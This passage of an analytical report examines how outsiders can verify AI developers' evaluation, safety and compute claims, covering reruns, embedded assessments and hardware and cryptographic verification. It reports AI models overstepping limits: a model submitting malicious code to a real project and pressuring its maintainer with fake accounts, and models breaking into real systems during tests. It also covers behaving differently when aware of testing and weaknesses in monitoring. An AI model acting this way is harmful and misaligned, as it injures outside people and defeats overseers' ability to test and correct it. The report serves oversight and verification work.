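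backslashN drew a similar conclusion from McCandlish's post, calling it bad news for international agreements that depend on monitoring large clusters. Nesov replied that it depends on how much computing the more dangerous capabilities need. If Fable 5.0 took 3×10²⁶ FLOP and newer methods are three times as efficient, a developer would still need 10²⁶ to equal it. Another threefold gain would bring that down to about 3×10²⁵, or some 11,000 H100s for 90 days.

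## Checking safety and evaluation claims

A safety test leaves almost no record outside the company that ran it, unlike a training run, which leaves traces in chip orders and electricity bills. If the model is on sale, outsiders can run the test again and produce a record independent of the developer, but it is a useful check only if both tests ran under nearly the same conditions. Outsiders can't rerun tests of an unreleased model, or of the developer's monitoring or training, on their own, so evaluators have to ask for access.

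### What has to be the same in both tests

Suppose a developer reports that its model correctly answered 30 per cent of 200 dangerous biology questions, and an outside group measures 45 per cent. The group should rule out several innocent explanations before calling the reported score false.

The two may have tested different versions of the model. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that outside testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates for launch. A score for "o3" could come from any of these versions.

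The instructions and tools may differ too. Testers usually run a model inside a scaffold, software that lets it run code, search the web or check its own work. They also decide how much computing power to use on each question. If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem at each attempt, and the attempts are independent, it has a 57 per cent chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts. One tester might count only the first attempt, while another might count a success on any of the eight.

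Both groups also have to use the same questions and score them the same way. If the model refused 100 of the 200 biology questions and answered 60 correctly, it scored 30 per cent on the whole set but 60 per cent on the questions it tried. If a model answers about 30 per cent of questions correctly on average, its scores on two different sets of 200 equally hard questions would differ by more than nine points about one time in twenty, just by chance.

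Developers generally want their models to score high on tests of useful skills and low on tests of dangerous ones. They can get a low score on a dangerous-skill test without misreporting anything, by giving the model no tools and a single attempt. If outsiders with better tools get a higher score, this shows that the model can do more harm than the developer's declaration implied, even if the declared figure was accurate. If outsiders also get a low score, they may have tested the model as weakly as the developer did.

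### OpenAI's o3 and Epoch AI's rerun

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25 per cent of the problems in FrontierMath, a mathematics test on which no other model had scored above 2 per cent. After OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, Epoch AI, which had developed the test, ran it on the released model and got about 10 per cent.

Epoch suggested three possible reasons: OpenAI might have used a stronger scaffold, it might have used more computing power, and it had tested on an older set of 180 problems, while Epoch used a newer set of 290. The model had also changed. The ARC Prize Foundation, which had tested the December version on a different set of puzzles, said that the released o3 was a different model, and an OpenAI employee said that the company had optimised it for speed and everyday use.

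The new problems can't explain the whole gap. A score of 25 per cent on 180 problems is 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180, a model that solved the same 45 and failed every new problem would still have scored 15.5 per cent. The rest must come from the model, the scaffold, the compute or chance, and chance is unlikely to account for much of a gap this size.

OpenAI's December figure may therefore have been correct. The company had said that the score came from "aggressive" computing settings, and its chart included a lower score close to Epoch's. But customers who expected the product they could buy to score 25 per cent would have been wrong.

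The test was not fully independent of OpenAI, which had paid for it and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch disclosed the funding only around the time of the December announcement, and said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train on the material. If a developer trained on a test's problems, its own score and an outsider's rerun would both be too high but would still match. Only a test on problems the developer had never seen would reveal the error.

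### The Llama 4 that people voted for

LMArena is a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. It turns the votes into ratings. A lead of 100 points means voters prefer the higher-rated model about 64 per cent of the time. In April 2025 Meta announced that its new model Llama 4 Maverick had a rating of 1417, which put it in second place.

LMArena's voters had seen a version of the model that Meta had optimised for conversation, not the one it released for download. Meta's announcement called that version experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made clearer that it had customised the model to please voters. LMArena then added the released version, which ranked 32nd.

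Members of the public cast the votes behind this reference record and LMArena counted them, so Meta couldn't write it itself. But Meta chose which model they voted on. The rating was accurate for that model and was weak evidence about the one people could download.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an analysis led by researchers at Cohere, another AI company, counted 27 versions that Meta had tested privately on LMArena before the release. LMArena disputed some of the paper's findings. Testing many versions can raise the best score even if no version is better than the others. If 27 equally good models each got a rating with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest rating would on average be about 20 points too high.

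### Tests of Claude in 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in a hacking exercise on a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In one case it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

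Nine in 43 is 21 per cent, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be between 11 and 35 per cent. A second tester who saw four such runs in 43 would not have contradicted AISI. The rate also applies only to the test conditions. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the test ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic uses on its generally available models, so an ordinary customer couldn't repeat it.

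AISI later replayed the scenario and changed one condition at a time, which identifies causes better than comparing two tests that differ in several ways. Telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Newer Claude models attacked less often, but their outputs also stated more often that they were being tested. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic agree that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model tested, but disagree on whether better training or awareness of the test explains the newer models' lower attack rate.

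Running the same test more times wouldn't settle this, because both explanations predict fewer attacks. A rerun can establish how a model behaves in a test, but if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, even a rerun that exactly reproduces the original result is weak evidence of how it behaves in ordinary use.

In other tests, the declared conditions were wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during evaluations built by a partner. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the open internet. Anyone comparing written test conditions would have recorded "no internet", because only the transcripts showed that Claude was connected.

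### Claims for which the developer holds the only record

Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access, including the transcript of the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic discovered this set in August while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. So the obligation to hand over records improved the disclosure before METR had drawn any conclusions.

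Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. Anthropic found no other incident of similar or worse severity. People could not have read that many transcripts, but a Claude model reviewing other Claude models may miss the same problems they miss. An outsider could estimate how much the search missed by reading a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, if Anthropic allowed it.

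Evaluators depend on the developer more for some models than for others. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists several assessments of the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen as done without company involvement, and those of GPT-5, Claude 3.7 and Claude Opus 5.5 as partnerships. Anyone can download the Chinese models and run them for as long as they like.

Outside evaluators cannot check many of developers' safety claims by testing a finished model, even with unlimited access to it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some of the worst risks may arise when a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Many risks also depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues that testing a final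 version could not have caught the incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI company Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

| Claim | Can an outsider check it alone? | What else the check needs |
|---|---|---|
| The released model scores 30 per cent on a public test | Yes | The exact version, scaffold, computing and scoring rules |
| It scored 30 per cent without its safeguards | Only if the model is downloadable | That version, from the developer |
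| An unreleased model is safe enough for internal use | No | The model and records of how staff use it |
| Monitors would catch serious misbehaviour | No | Monitoring records and permission to test the monitors |
| Training did not reward deception | No | Training data, intermediate versions and scoring rules |

### Two companies' loss curves

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published measurements of pretraining loss that no outsider can repeat. Pretraining loss is low when a model gives a high probability to the words that actually follow. OpenAI published its measurements in November 2026, in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, and Anthropic followed in December with the curve in Kaplan's article. Each company measured its models on its own data, which in OpenAI's case was its own program code.

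Loss is the average of −log p over all tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct token. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. A loss of 0.5 is a perplexity of about 1.65, which means the model was on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between 1.65 equally likely tokens.

The company with the lower loss may not have the better model, because some text is easier to predict than other text. Program code, for example, often repeats itself. The companies may also divide text into tokens differently. If one model splits a passage into 250 tokens with a loss of 0.8 each, and another splits it into 200 tokens with a loss of 1.0 each, the total loss is 200 in both cases, so the models predicted the passage equally well.

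The shapes of the curves are easier to compare. Larger tokens multiply every point on a curve by roughly the same number, and less predictable text adds roughly the same amount to every point. Neither changes how steep one part of a curve is relative to another. METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) calculated such a ratio for OpenAI and found that its loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Someone could calculate the same ratio for Anthropic to check whether its progress sped up at about the same time.

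Even this comparison is approximate. If a company began training more heavily on code, its models would improve faster on code than on other text. The loss would also fall if the training data included the test text or something very similar. METR took OpenAI's figures as given, so it checked what the curve implies without verifying the curve itself.

An evaluator could make the levels comparable as well by choosing a text that neither company had seen, running it through both companies' models and dividing each model's total loss by the number of characters. The evaluator would need access to old base models that the companies don't sell, but wouldn't have to see how either company trained them.

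### What METR saw of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that catastrophic harm from its models is unlikely. One part covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. The argument draws on capability tests, alignment tests, experience with earlier models and the company's monitoring of internal use. Outsiders can repeat some of the capability tests, but Anthropic holds nearly all the monitoring records.

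METR's reviewers read only the internal version of Anthropic's Risk Report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe the exercise as relatively lightweight. Their best guess was that the risk was low as of July 2026, as Anthropic claimed, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

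The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and after seeing them Jurkovic and colleagues thought the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version acknowledges that the monitoring doesn't cover all use of AI agents, but it doesn't describe specific weaknesses. Anthropic withheld those details to keep them out of search engines and the text used to train future models. That is a reasonable precaution, but it leaves the public with too favourable a view of the monitoring, and checking the public report for consistency can't correct that view.

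Anthropic could veto METR's review or redact any part of it. It redacted nothing, and METR says it changed none of its conclusions after Anthropic's comments. The review's criticism is believable because a company using its veto to protect its reputation would have removed the criticism first. A favourable conclusion is harder to interpret when the developer has a veto. Suppose an honest reviewer endorses 90 per cent of sound safety arguments and 20 per cent of unsound ones, so that a sound argument is 4.5 times as likely to be endorsed as an unsound one. If a developer secretly commissioned three independent reviews and published only a favourable one, the ratio would fall to about 2, so readers need to know how many reviews took place.

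METR had raised similar problems before. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible. It worried that the model's awareness of being tested had weakened the results, and noted some minor misbehaviour that Anthropic's alignment assessment had missed. METR was more confident because the public had already used the model for weeks without a major incident. There is no such outside evidence for a model that only the developer's staff use. In May, METR (2026) found that a different Anthropic report, on the automation of AI research, did not adequately support its conclusion.

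Greater access later allowed METR to test a numerical claim by Anthropic, which stated publicly in August that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. The company's central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it also considered a factor above two plausible. METR used the private figures to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

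The public statement was accurate if the true factor was 1.97, but nobody can measure such a factor to within 1.5 per cent. "About 2" would have given readers a better idea of how close the company was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. METR had extensive non-public data as well as the report. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended on the redacted material.

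### Who decides what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence" a few days later. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported in October that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over publication, citing two people familiar with the talks.

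The companies worried that evaluators might carry trade secrets from one developer to a rival and that a published finding might reveal how a model works. Reuters reports that the measures under discussion included having employees observe the evaluators and barring evaluators from working at two companies at the same time. A person with experience of such reviews said that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

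The concern is reasonable, since details of a training method can be very valuable to a competitor. But banning evaluators from working at two companies would make it harder to test the companies' models under the same conditions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, four companies shared their most capable internal models and non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR gave each company a private report, and the companies approved which non-public information it could disclose. If each evaluator could work at only one company, evaluators would have to pool their results afterwards to compare them in this way.

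*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before evaluators publish them. Security researchers commonly give software companies this time so that attackers can't exploit a flaw before the company fixes it. But once OpenAI has fixed a model, outsiders who rerun the test on the public version won't reproduce the finding. Unless OpenAI keeps the old version and lets someone test it, the evaluators' report will be the only evidence that the flaw existed.

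### OpenAI's embedded assessments

In an embedded assessment, outside evaluators work inside an AI developer and have access to its internal models and records. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised them "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first four organisations. Transluce is a nonprofit that studies how AI models behave, and Goodfire is a company that studies their internal workings.

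| Organisation | What it will assess | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo | Whether models could covertly work against their developer, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, after possible redactions |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including any that monitors missed | Samples of intermediate models, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Findings, after possible redactions |
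| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own alignment tests work | Six weeks with a handful of models and selected tests | One report, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | How models change internally during training | Model internals | Some findings, but mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of the pilot. OpenAI approves the staff members, decides on each request for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can publish a list of what it requested and what OpenAI refused. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but can't publish any results about it. The complete findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which can also hear disputes. The committee might therefore learn that OpenAI's tests had missed a serious problem in an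 internal model, but Transluce couldn't include this in its public report.

Transluce and its staff accept no payment for the pilot, though OpenAI covers computing costs. METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments either. This removes one of the pressures that Gujarat's auditors faced, but OpenAI still chooses the evaluators. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of organisations but thinks Goodfire's part looks more like contract work, because the work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

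Under its agreement with OpenAI, Apollo can publish something an OpenAI employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it separately. A fact that rests on OpenAI's confirmation is OpenAI's declaration rather than an independent record. If OpenAI declines to confirm, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits an essential part of the agreement. OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

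Critics said this was much less than Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher OpenAI had fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back. Transluce says its own access isn't comparable to an employee's.

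OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen its relationships with evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving evaluators deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. No law required OpenAI to admit any evaluators.

### The dispute over Apollo's scope

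In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was interpreting the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, calling this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". Chen was disappointed at what he saw as an attempt to influence a decision while talks continued. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, told Axios that the company had "leaned into safety and walked the walk on it".

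The two statements don't directly contradict each other. Chen disputes what OpenAI intended to give Apollo, and his word "initial" allows for more access later. Meinke describes how OpenAI interpreted the scope at the time. The signed agreement and the requests for access would show which description is more accurate, but neither side has published them.

OpenAI had announced that Apollo would assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developer's control, that strong tests do not bring out such behaviour, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. Records of one part of one model's training can provide evidence about the first claim for that part, but they can't show what models did when staff used them. According to Faisal, Nightingale concluded that the access was not enough to assess the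 claims.

Seeing only part of a model's training can greatly weaken the evidence, even for the first claim. Suppose training has five parts, a problem is equally likely to be in any of them, and Apollo would always recognise the problem if it saw that part. If Apollo sees one part, it will miss an existing problem 80 per cent of the time. A clean result is then only 1.25 times (1/0.8) as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Someone who was 80 per cent confident that training had caused no problem would become 83 per cent confident. If the developer chose which part Apollo saw, the evidence could be even weaker.

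EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the terms did not meet its standards for a credible embedded assessment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had proposed that evaluators try to verify or falsify specific safety claims. An evaluator who lacks the necessary records can then report a claim as untested, so readers won't mistake a narrow inspection for confirmation of the claim. Because Apollo had the right to describe the limits on its access, the disagreement is at least public while OpenAI can still widen that access.

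## Making records that the developer cannot rewrite

Apollo's assessors can examine only the records that OpenAI keeps and agrees to show them. A regulator checking training compute has the same problem when the developer owns the data centre. Demanding more logs wouldn't help much if the developer could edit them first. Several designs would limit the developer's ability to do this, mostly by using equipment it doesn't control to record the work as it happens.

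### Fixing a record early

A commitment is a cryptographic fingerprint of a record. The developer hands over the fingerprint before anyone asks to see the record. A program called a hash function makes the fingerprint by turning a file of any length into a short string. The same file always gives the same string, changing one character gives a completely different string, and nobody can reconstruct the file from the string.

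Suppose the developer hashes its job log every night and sends the regulator the hash, which is 32 bytes long with a common hash function. A year of hashes takes up less than 12 kilobytes. If the regulator asks in October for the log of 14 March, it can hash the file it receives and compare the result with the hash sent that night. If anyone has changed the log since, the two hashes will differ.

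Committing to a log in this way needs no special hardware, and it stops a developer from adjusting the log to fit evidence the regulator later discloses, as many firms in Ecuador did with their tax returns. But a developer that already plans to stay below a threshold can write a false log from the start and commit to that. The system for auditing fine-tuning in *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) therefore compares hashes to confirm that nobody has altered the stored data, and separately repeats the computation to check whether the provider did the work honestly.

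A developer that produces every commitment itself could commit to a consistent record of computing that never took place. In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang raise this problem and conclude that the scheme needs an independent witness, such as a device on the network cables.

### Capturing the traffic

Cankaya gives the most detailed account of such a scheme in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Cankaya designed the scheme for agreements between rival states such as the United States and China, so it assumes that neither side trusts the other's chips.

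Cankaya's scheme starts with network taps, devices that copy the traffic passing through a cable. The taps sit on the links between the AI servers and the outside world and hash all the traffic, including customers' questions and the model's answers, without interpreting it. Deutsche Börse already uses 60 devices to capture traffic on its exchange network in Frankfurt.

The hashes, which are part of the reference record, go straight to the regulator over an optical fibre. A splitter in the fibre gives the developer an identical copy of the signal, so it can confirm that the tap is sending only hashes. The developer keeps the traffic itself and writes a manifest, which is its declaration of what each group of hashes represents, such as the answer to a particular request.

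Later, the regulator chooses some hashes at random. The developer loads the matching data into a small group of isolated computers inside its own data centre. These computers check the data against the hashes and the manifest, then repeat the work, for instance by running the declared model on the same question to see whether it gives the same answer. At least three sets of computers do this separately, one trusted by each side and one by a third party. If their results match, they release a short verdict and no confidential data.

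The developer has to commit to every record before it knows which ones the regulator will choose, so it cannot select the evidence. It still writes the manifest, but if the regulator picks a false entry, that entry has to match the recomputed result to go undetected.

Repeating the work exactly is hard because chips round numbers, and the rounding depends on the order of the additions. Cankaya proposes that developers record the type of chip, the exact model, the software versions, how they divided the work among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Only the number of requests processed together changes from moment to moment while customers are using a model.

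The chips that repeat the work may themselves be untrustworthy. A small, simple computer therefore sends them the inputs but withholds the developer's claimed answer, so that a compromised chip can't copy it.

A developer that can't produce the data behind a hash fails the check outright. If the repeated work gives a different result, somebody has to investigate, because the cause may be a false manifest or a technical fault. If the computers get different results from one another, they release no verdict, and somebody has to investigate that too.

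### What exists so far

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, specify a device for capturing the traffic. They expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a few engineers for a few months, but hadn't built one when they published in June. Their software simulation handled 39 megabits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries about 2,500 times as much. They say other companies' equipment already processes traffic at such speeds. They acknowledge that a dishonest operator could get some hidden information past the device, chiefly in the model's answers.

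The taps are better suited to checking how a developer serves customers than how it trains models. Customers' questions and the model's answers cross the data centre's outer links, but most training traffic passes between chips inside the centre. Baker and colleagues calculate that storing everything from one tap on those inner connections would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. The tap would have to keep only a sample or process the data immediately. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (November 2026) reports that capturing traffic at full network speed remains an open problem.

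A regulator interested in training compute could still use the outer taps. If the taps show that serving customers took 60 per cent of a cluster's time, at most 40 per cent was left for training.

Researchers have built a system that commits to intermediate results inside a model during fine-tuning and later reruns randomly chosen parts of the computation. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, the system adds an overhead of 11 to 36 per cent to training. For a 14-billion-parameter model, it stores 179 to 304 gigabytes per 2,048 training examples, so a million examples would need roughly 90 to 150 terabytes.

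### How many records to check

If a share p of the records is false, the chance that one randomly chosen record is sound is 1 − p. The chance that k records are all sound is (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance of finding at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. Cankaya gives these results:

| Records checked | Chance of finding a false one if 1% are false | If 0.1% are false |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
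| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | More than 99.9% | 63% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% |

Three hundred checks are about as informative for a billion records as for a hundred thousand, so the number of checks doesn't have to grow with the size of the data centre.

The size of the data centre does matter when the regulator is looking for a fixed amount of hidden computing. The developer in the first section left out 1.5×10²⁴ FLOP. At a site with 10,000 H100s running at 40 per cent utilisation, that is about 1.2 per cent of a year's computing. If each record covers the same amount of computing, 300 checks would have a 97 per cent chance of finding a mislabelled record. At a site ten times larger, the share is 0.12 per cent and 300 checks would have only a 30 per cent chance. The regulator would need about 2,500 checks for a 95 per cent chance.

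The formula also assumes that every check recognises a false record. If 1 per cent of records are false and recomputation catches only half of those it checks, 300 checks have a 78 per cent chance of detecting at least one. Sound records can also fail. If glitches make one sound record in 10,000 fail, an honest developer has a 26 per cent chance of at least one failure in 3,000 checks. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to test the system for typical false alarms and agree in advance how to investigate a failure.

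### Five designs compared

Baker and colleagues describe six main methods. One relies on features inside AI chips, two on separate devices (network taps and sensors such as power meters), and three on people (whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence agencies). They consider whistleblower programmes the most ready, and expect that determined states could get around the technical methods until much more research is done. The table compares the technical designs, including two from 2026.

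| Design | What the regulator has to trust | What it leaves open | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network capture and recomputation | The taps, the isolated computers and the guards at the site | Work inside the cluster that the taps don't cover | Many parts exist, but the full system is untested |
| Chips that sign their own reports | The chip maker, and the secrecy of a key inside each chip | Chips without the feature | Basic versions on sale, not secure enough for this use |
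| Compute accounting | The list of chips and the estimate of their efficiency | Chips that aren't on the list | Chip-hours are easy to count, but converting them to FLOP needs research |
| Zero-knowledge proofs of training | The cryptography and an independent network witness | Several common kinds of model and training | About three years to a working version, by its designers' estimate |
| Bounding unexplained information | The device that all traffic passes through | How much computing took place inside | A plan for a prototype |

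### Chips that sign their own reports

A chip can report on its own work more precisely than any outside device can, because it handles the code and data directly. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) explains how signatures could make such reports credible. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, which uses them to create a private key for signing messages. The manufacturer also publishes certificates that let anyone confirm a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, or the manufacturer mishandles its own keys, a valid signature no longer proves that a message came from a genuine chip.

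A signed report could state that a chip trained a certain model using certain code and data. The developer might withhold an inconvenient report, so Baker and colleagues suggest that each chip count the reports it produces. If the count is 500 and the developer submits 499, the regulator knows that one is missing.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes putting a separate processor next to the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. The processors could combine their reports into a statement that training a model took less than a certain number of FLOP, without revealing the exact figure. A developer below the EU threshold could use that statement to show that it is below the threshold.

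The company being checked would have the chips for years, and existing security features have a poor record. According to Baker and colleagues, researchers found 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in the relevant technologies from chip makers Intel and AMD. Companies often can't repair such flaws after manufacture, and replacing four million AI chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also lists privacy, cost and long lead times as unsolved problems. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* concluded that signed reports from AI chips still need research before governments can rely on them.

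Estimates of how long this will take vary widely. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version of the separate processor in under two years and add it to existing chips. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years, including the time to certify and install them throughout a cluster.

Signed reports may be useful sooner for safety tests. The UK AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined, in which existing security features kept both the model and the test questions confidential. A signature can also show which version of a model was tested. If the developer's public service signed its answers in the same way, customers could confirm that they were using that version. LMArena's voters had no way to check this with Llama 4.

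### Accounting for every chip-hour

In Baker and colleagues' simplest version of compute accounting, the regulator counts the chip-hours and divides the verified work by the amount an efficient chip could do in an hour.

Suppose a cluster of 10,000 H100s ran for a year, or 87.6 million chip-hours, and the developer's verified uses add up to 1.09×10²⁶ FLOP. At 35 per cent utilisation, that work would take nearly all of those chip-hours. If the chips could have run at 45 per cent, the same work would have taken 68 million. The remaining 20 million would be enough for another 3.1×10²⁵ FLOP, three times the EU threshold.

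A regulator will suspect honest developers whose software is slow if it assumes high efficiency, and may miss a large run if it assumes low efficiency. Baker and colleagues suggest that it assume the best utilisation achievable in practice and help slower developers reach it. The regulator could also measure power use. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the amount of undeclared computing consistent with a given series of power readings, but it is unclear how tight such limits can be when an operator is trying to deceive the regulator.

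Accounting also misses chips the regulator doesn't know exist. Baker and colleagues point out that a dishonest developer will choose the route on which it is least likely to be caught. If a regulator can detect 95 per cent of undeclared runs at known sites but only 30 per cent of hidden clusters, it will catch such a developer about 30 per cent of the time. The regulator would then gain more from better records of chip sales than from more spending on taps.

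### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data it used. With such proofs, the regulator would no longer need trusted computers inside the data centre to examine the developer's secrets.

Such proofs are already fast enough for spot checks on smaller models in use. One system takes 803 seconds on a single chip to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. Cankaya calculates that a company with 200,000 chips could use 100 of them to prove about 11,000 randomly chosen requests a day. If every proof succeeded, the regulator could be 95 per cent confident that less than 0.028 per cent of that day's requests broke the rules.

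Training involves far more computation, and Baker and colleagues cited an estimate that proving it would multiply that computation by about 500,000. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think they can avoid nearly all of the added computation by proving only randomly chosen parts. The developer would commit to the model's design, training data and starting parameters before the run, and to intermediate results throughout it. Devices on the network would commit to the traffic between machines. An auditor could then pick a training step and demand a proof that the committed procedure produced those results and that traffic.

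The paper estimates that the system, which nobody has built yet, would add about 2 to 10 per cent to the cost of a training run, or $2 million to $10 million on a run costing $100 million. Most of this would come from making the chips do their arithmetic in a fixed order. The paper estimates that a working version would take about 36 months and lists 13 problems to solve first. The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, reinforcement learning, or training across several data centres, so a regulator that adopted it as it stands would be unable to check much of what developers now do.

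### Limiting what can leave unexplained

*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, a 2026 proposal, starts from the idea that undeclared computing is of little use if its results can't leave the building. All traffic passes through a device that records commitments. The regulator picks an output at random, and the developer must show that a permitted computation on the recorded inputs predicts that output well.

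A token that the permitted computation predicted with probability p contains −log₂ p bits of unexplained information, which is 1 bit if p is 0.5 and about 0.014 bits if p is 0.99. Better predictions leave less room for hidden results. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that current methods leave about 0.1 bits per token unexplained, out of a possible 17. An answer of 1,000 tokens would then contain only about 100 unexplained bits, but a large data centre produces so many answers that the total is substantial.

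The proposal describes three ways to repeat the computation confidentially: the developer runs it inside an enclosure the regulator controls, the regulator runs it inside an enclosure the developer controls, or the developer supplies a zero-knowledge proof. None of them directly measures how many FLOP a training run took, so a regulator enforcing a compute threshold would still need compute accounting.

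### A record keeper the developer doesn't choose

Even a perfect tap needs a company to install it, maintain it and store its hashes. If the developer hires that company and can replace it, the company has the same reason to be lenient that Gujarat's auditors had. A regulator could instead appoint the company for a fixed term and pay it from a fund to which all large developers contribute, though nobody has tried this with AI developers.

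Because hashes reveal nothing about the underlying records, several organisations can hold copies of the hashes. One unaltered copy is enough to expose a change. Suppose each of three organisations has a 20 per cent chance of giving in to pressure to replace a hash. If they decide independently, the chance that all three do so is 0.8 per cent.

A national regulator can also do without much of Cankaya's machinery, which exists because rival states fear sabotaged chips. It can send inspectors, seal equipment and go to court. Scher and Thiergart similarly argue that physical inspection under international agreements can often substitute for technology that isn't ready. An inspector who reads the power meters and collects a signed copy of the job log each week would provide less certainty than a tap, but could start much sooner.

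### Employees as a source outside the logs

Employees may know that a log was false from the start. Baker and colleagues count 529 listed contributors to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. They propose letting employees confidentially see what their employer has declared. The developer would regularly send many employees to the regulator's office for private visits of equal length, so that the visits would not reveal who had reported a problem.

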